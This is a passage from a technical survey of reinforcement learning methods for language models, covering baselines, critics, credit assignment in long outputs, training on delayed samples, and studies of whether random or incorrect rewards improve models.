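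On Sokoban, GRPO hardly improved on the untrained model. Small batches are one possible reason, since Wei and colleagues found that GRPO needed large batches to match PPO.

#### Group mean or batch mean

A second dispute is about the batch mean that REINFORCE++ uses as its baseline. In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single number cannot suit both easy and hard prompts. They estimated each prompt's true success rate from 256 outputs and compared it with the baseline. Their alternative combines the rewards of other prompts, weighting them differently for each prompt based on earlier estimates of prompt difficulty. It reduced the baseline's mean squared error by 69%.

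But a less accurate baseline does not always lead to worse training. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. One used 128 prompts per update, with one output each and the batch mean as the baseline. The other used 32 prompts, with four outputs each and the group mean as the baseline. On two years of AIME problems, the batch mean was ahead by an average of 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations, but the group mean was ahead by 0.22 points over the last seven. Both differences are smaller than the typical change from one evaluation to the next, about 0.8 points.

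The choice of training problems may explain why the batch mean did so well. At the start of training, the model solved each problem between 20% and 80% of the time. If the success rates are spread evenly over this range, the batch mean estimates a prompt's success rate with a mean squared error of 0.03, while the group mean, taken over the prompt's three other outputs, has an error of 0.073. If the rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the errors are 0.083 and 0.056. With four outputs per prompt, the group mean is therefore more accurate only when the problems vary widely in difficulty. Using the batch mean also allows more prompts per batch, which reduces the noise from differences between prompts.

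#### Whether to divide by length

Hu and colleagues divide by output length, a step that Liu and colleagues removed because they considered it a bias. When Hu and colleagues gave every token equal weight instead, the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates.

They attribute this to the combination with a batch mean. Suppose a correct output has 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. If every token has equal weight, their total weights are 50 and −150, so the wrong output dominates the update. In GRPO the imbalance is usually smaller, because outputs for the same prompt tend to have similar lengths.

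If the samples come from the current model, this imbalance adds noise but no bias. Hu and colleagues, however, trained on samples from slightly older versions of the model, so the drift that score centering removes may have made the problem worse. Dividing by length can be a useful safeguard in a system that trains on older samples, even though it distorts the gradient in a simpler system.

### Does training need a value function?

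Evidence from language models contradicts Sutton and colleagues' claim that rapid learning requires a value function, at least if the claim is meant as a general rule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly without one, and in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, a running average of rewards did at least as well as a learned baseline.

A weaker version of the claim holds, because the successful methods still estimate value. The mean reward of several outputs for a prompt estimates how well the policy does on that prompt, which is what a critic would predict before the first token. Removing the baseline can severely hurt performance. Hu and colleagues tested a version that learned only from successes, as REINFORCE does with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. The model trained this way stopped using a programming tool and scored 9.8% on mathematics problems that allowed it, compared with 36.2%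 when the batch mean was the baseline.

A language model can attempt the same prompt as often as needed, so methods such as RLOO and GRPO can estimate the expected reward by averaging the rewards from several attempts instead of training a critic to predict it. But they estimate it only at the start of the output, so every token in that output gets the same advantage. A critic can also estimate how the expected reward changes partway through. PPO, which uses a critic, had at least twice GRPO's success rate on Sokoban and FrozenLake, where one wrong move can lose the game.

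## Assigning credit inside long outputs

GRPO and RLOO give every token of an output the same credit. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and an agent may call tools dozens of times. The credit assignment problem is working out which of these steps raised or lowered the reward.

### A solution that fails at step seven

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and starts with a 50% chance of reaching the right answer. Its third step contains a useful idea, which raises the chance to 80%. Its seventh step contains an error that it cannot repair, so the reward is 0. The last three rows of the table show three ways to credit the steps:

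| | Steps 1–2 | Step 3 | Steps 4–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of success after the step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus the prompt's average | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward minus the chance before the step | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Change in the chance | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

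Subtracting the prompt's average, as GRPO does, penalizes the useful idea as much as the error. In the next row, using a critic only as a baseline removes the penalty from the steps after the error but still penalizes steps 4 to 6. The last row isolates the two steps that mattered, but it uses estimated chances instead of the reward, so errors in the estimates can bias the gradient.

If the estimated chances of success are exact, all three methods give the same gradient on average. Outputs that contain the useful third step succeed 80% of the time, so even the first method gives that step an average credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The methods differ in how many samples it takes for this average to emerge. Finer credit therefore reduces noise, and it does so by adjusting the credit of each step separately, whereas a better estimate of the prompt's difficulty shifts the credit of all steps equally.

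More samples per prompt would also average out the noise, but long outputs are slow to generate. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Generating the samples took 81.8% of the running time, even though it used four times as many processors as computing the gradients. In *Li²SAO* (2026), one attempt at a software task may take up to 300 rounds of tool use and an hour.

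### Sampling completions from each prefix

The most direct way to find a prefix's value is to have the model finish the output from there several times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) splits each solution into reasoning steps and samples nine completions from the prefix before each step. The average reward of the completions is the prefix's value, and a step's credit is the change in value, as in the last row of the table. The model does not train on these completions.

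The time-dependent variant of SCST also completed the output from every prefix, but it used a single greedy completion, and only as a baseline. VinePPO uses its completions to replace the reward as well. It samples them, so the values are those of the policy being trained, and the gradient is unbiased even with one completion per prefix. More completions reduce the noise. In the example, nine completions estimate the 0.8 chance before step seven with a standard error of 0.13, which is precise enough to detect the drop to zero.

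For a solution with ten equally long steps, the method generates nine completions from each of the ten prefixes, which add up to about 50 times the length of the solution. But generation is fast enough that each training step took at most twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained both models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. On the same hardware, the smaller model trained with VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time and a ninth of the training steps. The larger model needed about two thirds of PPO's time. VinePPO differs from PPO only in its value estimates, so the improvement comes from more accurate credit, which saved more time than the extra generation took.

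The VinePPO paper also examined why PPO's critic did worse, estimating the true value of each prefix from 256 completions. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a good critic. But given five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix, it picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. A critic can probably achieve a high explained variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, which is little help in choosing the next step. The PPO critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank.

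VinePPO is harder to use for agents. If an agent has edited files or placed an order, returning to an earlier prefix means restoring the files or undoing the order. Generating samples already takes up most of the training time on such tasks, and VinePPO's extra completions would add to it.

### A separate baseline for each token

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, use neither extra completions nor a critic. They start from the variance-minimizing baseline, an average reward in which outputs with larger gradients count for more, and compute a separate one for each token position $t$ from a group of $N$ outputs:

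$$B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_t^{(i)} R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(1 - 2\,p_j(y_j) + \sum_v p_j(v)^2\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's next-token probabilities at step $j$. The bracketed expression is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits, $\mathbf{1}_a - p$. It serves as a proxy for the squared length of the gradient with respect to all the parameters, which would require a separate computation for every token. It equals 0.78 when the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the second token is sampled, and it is almost zero when the sampled token has a probability close to 1.

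Suppose a group contains one correct and one wrong output. If their weights are 10 and 30 at token 100, the baseline there is 0.25. If the weights have grown to 60 and 40 by token 500, the baseline is 0.6. The correct output's credit falls from 0.75 to 0.4, and the wrong output's falls from −0.25 to −0.6.

These changes reflect how uncertain the model has been, not whether a particular step helped. With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline never falls below 0, so no token in a failed output can receive positive credit. The method reduces noise, but it would not single out step seven in the ten-step example.

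Li and colleagues trained one model to answer in a single turn and another to use Python for up to five turns. The table gives each method's best accuracy during training, in percent:

| Test | GRPO | One weighted baseline per prompt | One weighted baseline per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single turn | 31.4 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| AIME 2025, single turn | 25.3 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| AIME 2024, with Python | 27.6 | 30.6 | 41.5 |
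| AIME 2025, with Python | 18.5 | 21.2 | 28.1 |

The competing runs tended to collapse after a surge in gradient size, so part of the improvement comes from being able to train longer. Because of the lower noise, the method also did about as well with 4 outputs per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in the single-turn setting and 68% fewer with Python.

The experiments also suggest that output length is an unreliable measure of gradient size. Han and Hu expected squared gradients to grow with length, but Li and colleagues found that longer outputs in a group could have smaller totals. When they based the weights on length, training collapsed early.

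### Critics with extra information

Bahdanau and colleagues (2016) gave their critic the reference translation, which the actor did not receive. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), from Mistral AI, applies this idea to current language models. Its critic may receive the correct answer, a solved puzzle, or the other outputs for the same prompt along with their rewards. Like any baseline, the critic's estimate must not depend on the current token, so the critic never receives later tokens or the output's own reward.

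Venkatraman and colleagues use their critic's estimates only as a baseline, whereas the full actor-critic method of 2016 replaced the reward with its critic's estimates. They also compared critics with and without the extra information under otherwise identical settings, which the 2016 paper did not do.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in four settings, with two or three runs of each method:

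- **Reasoning Gym**, a mixture of automatically generated reasoning problems, with one output per prompt and again with eight. The critic saw the correct answer.
- **CodeIO**, which asks for the output of a program or an input that would produce a given output. The critic saw the three other outputs for the prompt and their rewards.
- **Sudoku**, where the model fills in one cell per turn. The critic saw the solved grid.

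The critic with extra information gave the highest reward in all four settings. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku, where the extra information helped most. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic must almost solve the puzzle itself, whereas a critic with the solution only has to compare the grid with it. The extra information also raised the critic's explained variance in every setting. Since this information enters the gradient only through the baseline, the higher reward comes from less noise in the gradient.

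#### Blending the critic with the group mean

A new critic is often worse than a simple average. The paper's second method, TETHER, therefore mixes the leave-one-out baseline $b$ with the critic's value $V$:

$$b_{\text{mix}} = (1-\rho)\,b + \rho\,V$$

Training starts with $\rho = 0$. After each batch, the method calculates which $\rho$ would have best predicted the rewards, moves a smoothed estimate towards that value, and uses the estimate for the next batch. For example, if the other outputs' rewards average 0.6, the critic predicts 0.2, and $\rho$ is 0.5, then the baseline is 0.4.

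With an ordinary critic, this mixture beat the critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and a set of formal proofs, matched it on CodeIO, and still did worse on Sudoku. The mixture is a relatively safe way for a developer who already uses GRPO to introduce a critic. But Venkatraman and colleagues did not give each method the same total computation, and the critic needs its own processors.

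Another experiment suggests that critics can do more than reduce noise. On Reasoning Gym, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 significantly raised the rewards achieved with both kinds of critic. At this value, the final reward has a weight of about 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token output, and the critic's estimates account for the remaining weight. The best $\lambda$ for long outputs may lie between 0.95 and 1, a range that Ahmadian and colleagues did not test.

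#### Using the critic only when it predicts well

EVPO, the switching method of Pan and colleagues, uses either the critic or the average reward and never blends them. It switches when the critic's explained variance crosses zero. Of the switching points they tested between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best. With a higher threshold, training went well at first but collapsed later, when the critic was necessary. A lower threshold slowed early learning because the untrained critic was noisy.

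The method usually relied more on the critic as training progressed. On FrozenLake, it began relying less on the critic around step 80, when learning stalled and the critic's predictions got worse, an adjustment that a schedule fixed in advance would not have made.

EVPO reduces noise but doesn't save memory, because it keeps training the critic even when it doesn't use the critic's estimates. It also chooses the baseline using rewards from the batch it is about to train on, which can introduce a small bias. TETHER avoids this by using only earlier batches. Both methods evaluate the critic by how well it predicts rewards overall, but VinePPO's results show that a critic can do this well and still be unable to rank the next steps.

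### Reading the value from the model itself

A separate critic may be unnecessary if the policy's chance of success can be predicted from its own internal activations. Choi and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts the average reward for a prompt from activations recorded while the model reads the prompt and writes an answer, and from the model's uncertainty about its tokens. Ordinary training already produces the activations, so the prediction takes almost no extra compute.

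They trained two models on problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming and science, with equal computation for every method. The table gives the average over 17 tests:

| Method | Outputs per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Value from internal activations | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

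The comparison with RLOO is the most informative because both methods sample two outputs per prompt and differ mainly in the baseline. In a separate test on mathematics, the method scored 50.1, compared with 49.3 for PPO with a full-size critic that estimated a value for every token. When the method predicted an answer's baseline from that same answer instead of the other one, the score fell to 40.7, evidently because a baseline that depends on the sampled output introduces bias.

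The prediction is a single number for the whole output, so every token still receives the same credit. The gains come from less noise and from not needing a critic. This approach matched a token-by-token critic on mathematics, which suggests that finer credit contributes little there, at least when an ordinary critic assigns it.

### What delayed samples do to the gradient

Training agents adds a timing problem, because one attempt at a task may take a minute and another an hour. Developers therefore often run generation and training at the same time, so the model learns from samples that older versions of it wrote. Comparing outputs for the same prompt increases the delay between generating a sample and training on it, because finished attempts may have to wait for the slowest one.

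Multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio $\pi/\mu$ between the current model $\pi$ and the older version $\mu$ corrects for the change in that token's probability but, as in PPO, not for the change in the probability of its prefix. Hu and colleagues use a classical argument to bound the error that remains. With $L$ for the estimate of expected reward that training then follows, the bound is

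$$|J(\pi) - L(\pi)| \le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two versions at token $t$, measured as the probability that would have to move between tokens to make them agree. For an output of 1,000 tokens with $A_{\max} = 1$, a difference of 0.0001 per token limits the error to 0.02. A difference of 0.001 gives a limit of 2, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

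This bound grows with the square of the output length, as the error bound for teacher forcing does. Delayed samples bring back a milder form of exposure bias.

### One sample per prompt, with a critic

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that samples one output per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. SAO needs a critic because it has no other outputs for comparison. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in training.

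SAO ignores any token whose ratio $\pi/\mu$ falls outside a fixed range, such as 0.7 to 6. This is stricter than PPO's clipping, which also depends on the sign of the advantage. SAO's critic takes two training steps for every step of the policy.

SAO's advantage formula also skips the text that tools return. If a search finds the right document, the chance of success rises during the returned text, which the model did not write. SAO compares the critic's value estimate at the end of one action with its estimate at the start of the next, so the search gets credit for the improvement.

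The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model, with 128 outputs per update for every method. GRPO divided them among 16 prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests with Python and on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's filter | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
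| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores are the last ones before the collapse. Filtering out stale tokens accounts for 65% to 80% of SAO's lead over GRPO on the mathematics tests. The remaining lead of about four points appeared only after about 400 steps, and it reflects the combined effect of the critic and of having eight times as many different prompts in each batch.

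Other experiments give more direct evidence that the critic helped. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, no better than before reinforcement learning. When they kept the critic but gave it only one training step per policy step, accuracy was 95.0%. Assigning credit more finely also helped. After 400 steps, accuracy was 89.8% with a critic that estimated a separate value for every token, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% for two versions that estimated one value per turn.

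### One sample per prompt, without a critic

FlashREINFORCE, which Hu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA published in November 2026, also uses a single output per prompt but replaces the critic with the average reward of the batch. It measures how far the current model's probability for each token has moved since the output was written, and discards the whole output if the average change is too large. With $p$ for the old probability of the sampled token and $q$ for the current one, the measure is

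$$d = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.020, while raising it from 0.010 to 0.012 gives only 0.0002. Both are 20% increases, but the first moves far more probability.

The method rejects whole outputs because ignoring a single token leaves the later tokens with the same outdated prefix. In a test that used the same measure and threshold for both approaches, training stayed stable for 2,160 updates when whole outputs were rejected. Rejecting single tokens made training collapse by update 1,237, when accuracy on one mathematics test had fallen from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%. SAO also filters single tokens, but its runs of about 1,000 steps were stable. This may be because it uses a different filter, or because the runs were too short for the problem to appear.

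A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 6,000 updates on samples about four updates old improved from 21.7% to 33.7% on two years of AIME problems. Without the filter, it reached 30.6%. A 30-billion-parameter model with a Python tool averaged 67.1% on three tests after 800 updates, compared with 60.3% for GRPO, even though its samples were about eight updates old and GRPO's were only one update old.

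Sampling each prompt once contributes little to this lead. The batch mean and the group mean did about equally well when Hu and colleagues used the same loss and filter for both. Single samples save time because no output has to wait for others, and they don't lower accuracy. The method assigns credit no more finely than GRPO does, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could distribute it better across the turns of a long task.

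### When a critic pays for itself

For single answers to mathematics problems, an ordinary critic rarely seems worth the extra compute. A linear regression on the model's own activations did as well as a full-size critic, and GRPO, which has no critic, can match PPO if batches are large. VinePPO shows that accurate credit assignment can help even on these problems, but it estimated credit from extra samples rather than from a critic.

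The case for a critic is stronger when samples take a lot of time or compute to generate and the chance of success changes sharply along the way. PPO far outperformed GRPO on Sokoban and FrozenLake. Jiang and colleagues report that GRPO becomes unstable as tasks involve more rounds of interaction, while PPO remains stable but learns slowly because its critic must be trained first.

Even on such tasks, the critic has to be good. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, and SAO's results depended on how its critic was trained. Extra information, a longer warm-up and a fallback to the average reward each make a critic more likely to help. The extra information is easy to provide when a reference answer exists.

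SAO's experiments suggested that training on single samples fails without a critic, but FlashREINFORCE succeeded without one, using a plain batch average and a different way of handling old samples. A critic should therefore have to outperform a stable method like this, not just a version of GRPO that collapses. The published results do not show whether SAO or FlashREINFORCE is better, because they use different starting models and test settings. A fair comparison would give both the same total computation, including the processors that the critic occupies.

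## How much of the gain comes from the reward

The methods described so far are designed to improve a model by making highly rewarded outputs more probable. To test whether this explains the gains, researchers have replaced the correct reward with one that is constant, random or based on wrong answers. Some models improved almost as much as they did with the correct reward.

When a model's score rises during training, there are three possible explanations of the reward's role. The reward may be irrelevant, if the updates would have helped whatever reward each output received. It may select among existing behaviors, so that good outputs the model already wrote occasionally become frequent. Or it may help the model learn to solve problems it could not solve before.

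### A constant reward in translation

A supervised translation model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and REINFORCE draws only a few samples at each prefix. Choshen and colleagues argued that these samples are therefore almost always tokens that are already probable. If the rewards are positive and there is no baseline, training makes these tokens even more probable, although a less probable token may be better. They called this the peakiness effect.

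They tested it in the same single-token simulation they used for minimum risk training, with 30,715 tokens and starting logits from a real translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. As with minimum risk training, only a target that started second became the most probable token. Targets that started third or fourth did not become the most probable within 100,000 steps. Those that started lower hardly gained any probability in a million steps, roughly the length of a real training run. The learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one, so real training could be even slower.

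In their translation model, the reference token was not the top choice at about a third of the prefixes, and in half of those cases it ranked fourth or lower. But the simulation may be too pessimistic about such cases because it treats each prefix separately, whereas in a real network a correction learned at one prefix can carry over to similar ones.

Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English model twice, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a reward of 1 for every sample. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the real reward and to 30.72 with the constant one. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 with the real reward.

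Subtracting a baseline that made the average reward zero stopped the model from improving. If the gains had come from differences between rewards, the baseline should have sped up learning.

### Why a constant reward changes the model

With a constant reward, the average REINFORCE update is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. But a single update is not zero, because it depends on which token the model sampled.

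Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the reward is always 1 and the learning rate is 1. Sampling the first token raises its logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, which changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Sampling the second token does the reverse. The two updates average to zero, but a training step applies only one of them, and either one lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58.

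If two tokens start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, an update has a four in five chance of raising the larger probability to 0.806 and a one in five chance of lowering it to 0.773. The average stays very close to 0.8. But training visits most prefixes only a few times, so the preferred token gains probability at most of them. Choshen and colleagues took one step with a constant reward from each of 10,000 realistic starting points. The combined probability of the top ten tokens rose far more often than it fell, and the average entropy dropped from 2.9 to 2.85.

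Sharper probabilities alone do not explain a higher BLEU score. Greedy decoding, for example, produces the same text as long as the same tokens remain most probable. The order of the tokens must have changed at some prefixes, and with both rewards more reference tokens ranked first after training and fewer ranked second. The researchers also decided when to stop training by measuring BLEU on separate development sentences, which uses reference translations even if the reward does not. This may have turned random drift into a small gain.

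### Familiar and unfamiliar text

If the reward did not matter, human feedback could not teach a model new preferences. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore repeated the test in two settings. In both, they trained a German–English model on TED talk subtitles with BLEU as the reward. The model had already received supervised training, on the same subtitles in the in-domain setting and on a different collection of texts in the cross-domain setting.

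The table gives BLEU with beam search. The last column shows how much the average probability of the top token rose in the cross-domain setting:

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Cross-domain BLEU | Rise in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU as the reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU, rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
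| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised training on the subtitles | – | 29.38 | 25% |

Sharpening cannot account for the cross-domain model's gains. The constant reward sharpened the model the most but did not improve its translations, and supervised training produced the largest improvement with the least sharpening. With a lower learning rate, the constant reward still added only 0.09 points.

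Rescaling the reward or subtracting an average as a baseline makes some rewards negative, so training can also make bad samples less likely. This helped in both settings, although the baseline had stopped Choshen and colleagues' model from learning.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes samples more varied. In the in-domain setting, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. In the cross-domain setting, a higher temperature lowered BLEU to 21.6 and a lower one raised it to 23.8, probably because many of the model's less likely translations of unfamiliar text were poor.

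The in-domain results help explain the earlier finding. Choshen and colleagues also used the same collection of texts for supervised training and reinforcement learning, so there was little to gain from the reward. Their experiment supports the claim that the reward is irrelevant in that setting, but not in general.

### Random and incorrect rewards in mathematics

The question returned with verifiable rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500:

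| An output earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| It matched an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. A constant reward would have done nothing, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same problem. Random rewards create such differences, so training still changes the model.

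Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the correct reward was clearly better for Qwen too. The other rewards' effects on Qwen's accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5 points.

#### Existing habits

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. The solutions with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

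Shao and colleagues then encouraged the use of code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models, which did not use code well.

Code explains only part of the gain. When the researchers withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 accuracy by as much as before. With correct rewards, the share of solutions with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the correct reward did more than strengthen the habit of writing code.

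#### Contaminated tests

A model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without the whole question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none.

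Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that spurious rewards had only helped the model recall answers it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect in Qwen to memorization.

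#### Clipping

A model's habits and memorized answers don't explain how random rewards could favor them. The average advantage under random rewards is zero, so the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping keeps them from canceling. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before clipping stops it, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. This would favor tokens the model is already likely to produce. Without clipping, they found no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

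Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They report that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is noise that largely averages out, while a small bias can build up over many steps. Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and still gave clipping as the explanation.

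Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because these rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are correct, random rewards give the correct outputs, on average, $n(G-n)/G$ less total credit than correct rewards would. With 16 outputs, this loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are. The smaller loss may explain why training is more stable for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

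#### The state of the model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, looked for the effect at different stages in the training of one model, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and compared correct rewards with random ones:

| Stage of training | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
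|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Soon after the switch to more selected, task-focused text | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

The random-reward gain in the last row came from four of eight runs. At other checkpoints in the same stage, the mean change was as low as −11.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of twelve checkpoints. Random rewards can therefore help even without contaminated problems, but they don't do so reliably.

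In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the models from the last two rows on the same two sets of saved outputs, with the same random rewards. The later model gained 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 for the earlier model. So the effect depends on the model being trained as well as on which outputs happen to be rewarded.

They also replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned to solve particular problems from these prompts, so training must have brought out an ability it already had.

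The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence that the reward doesn't matter is strongest for Qwen2.5-Math on older tests, but at the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, nearly all of the gain depended on correct rewards.

### Many attempts at each problem

A correct reward can be essential without giving the model any new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

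Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt at mathematics, programming and image-based problems, but the base models overtook them as $k$, the number of attempts, grew to the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the trained model. During a single training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 kept falling.

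Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the solutions to 25 problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Results were similar on programming problems, where unit tests are hard to pass by guessing.

One study compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and ReMax. For all six, the trained model's success rate on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The gap differed by only 1.3 points between the best and worst algorithms, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to it in these experiments.

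#### Entropy loss

Models trained by reinforcement learning usually become less varied. According to an approximation that Chen and colleagues quote, the change in entropy after one update is roughly proportional to

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Entropy falls when the outputs that the model already finds probable earn the higher rewards, which is common in a model that is already good at the task. The approximation leaves out clipping, which lowered entropy in their runs with random rewards. Without clipping, entropy rose.

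Accuracy could improve in both cases, so a gain does not require lower entropy. Lower entropy also does not guarantee a gain, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

A loss of entropy explains part of the decline in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given many attempts. Adding a small KL penalty left success on one attempt about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

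### Learning something new

These results support the claim that the reward selects among existing behaviors, but they don't rule out that reinforcement learning can do more. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. They found that distillation did raise pass@k at every number of attempts, because the model learned from a stronger model's solutions.

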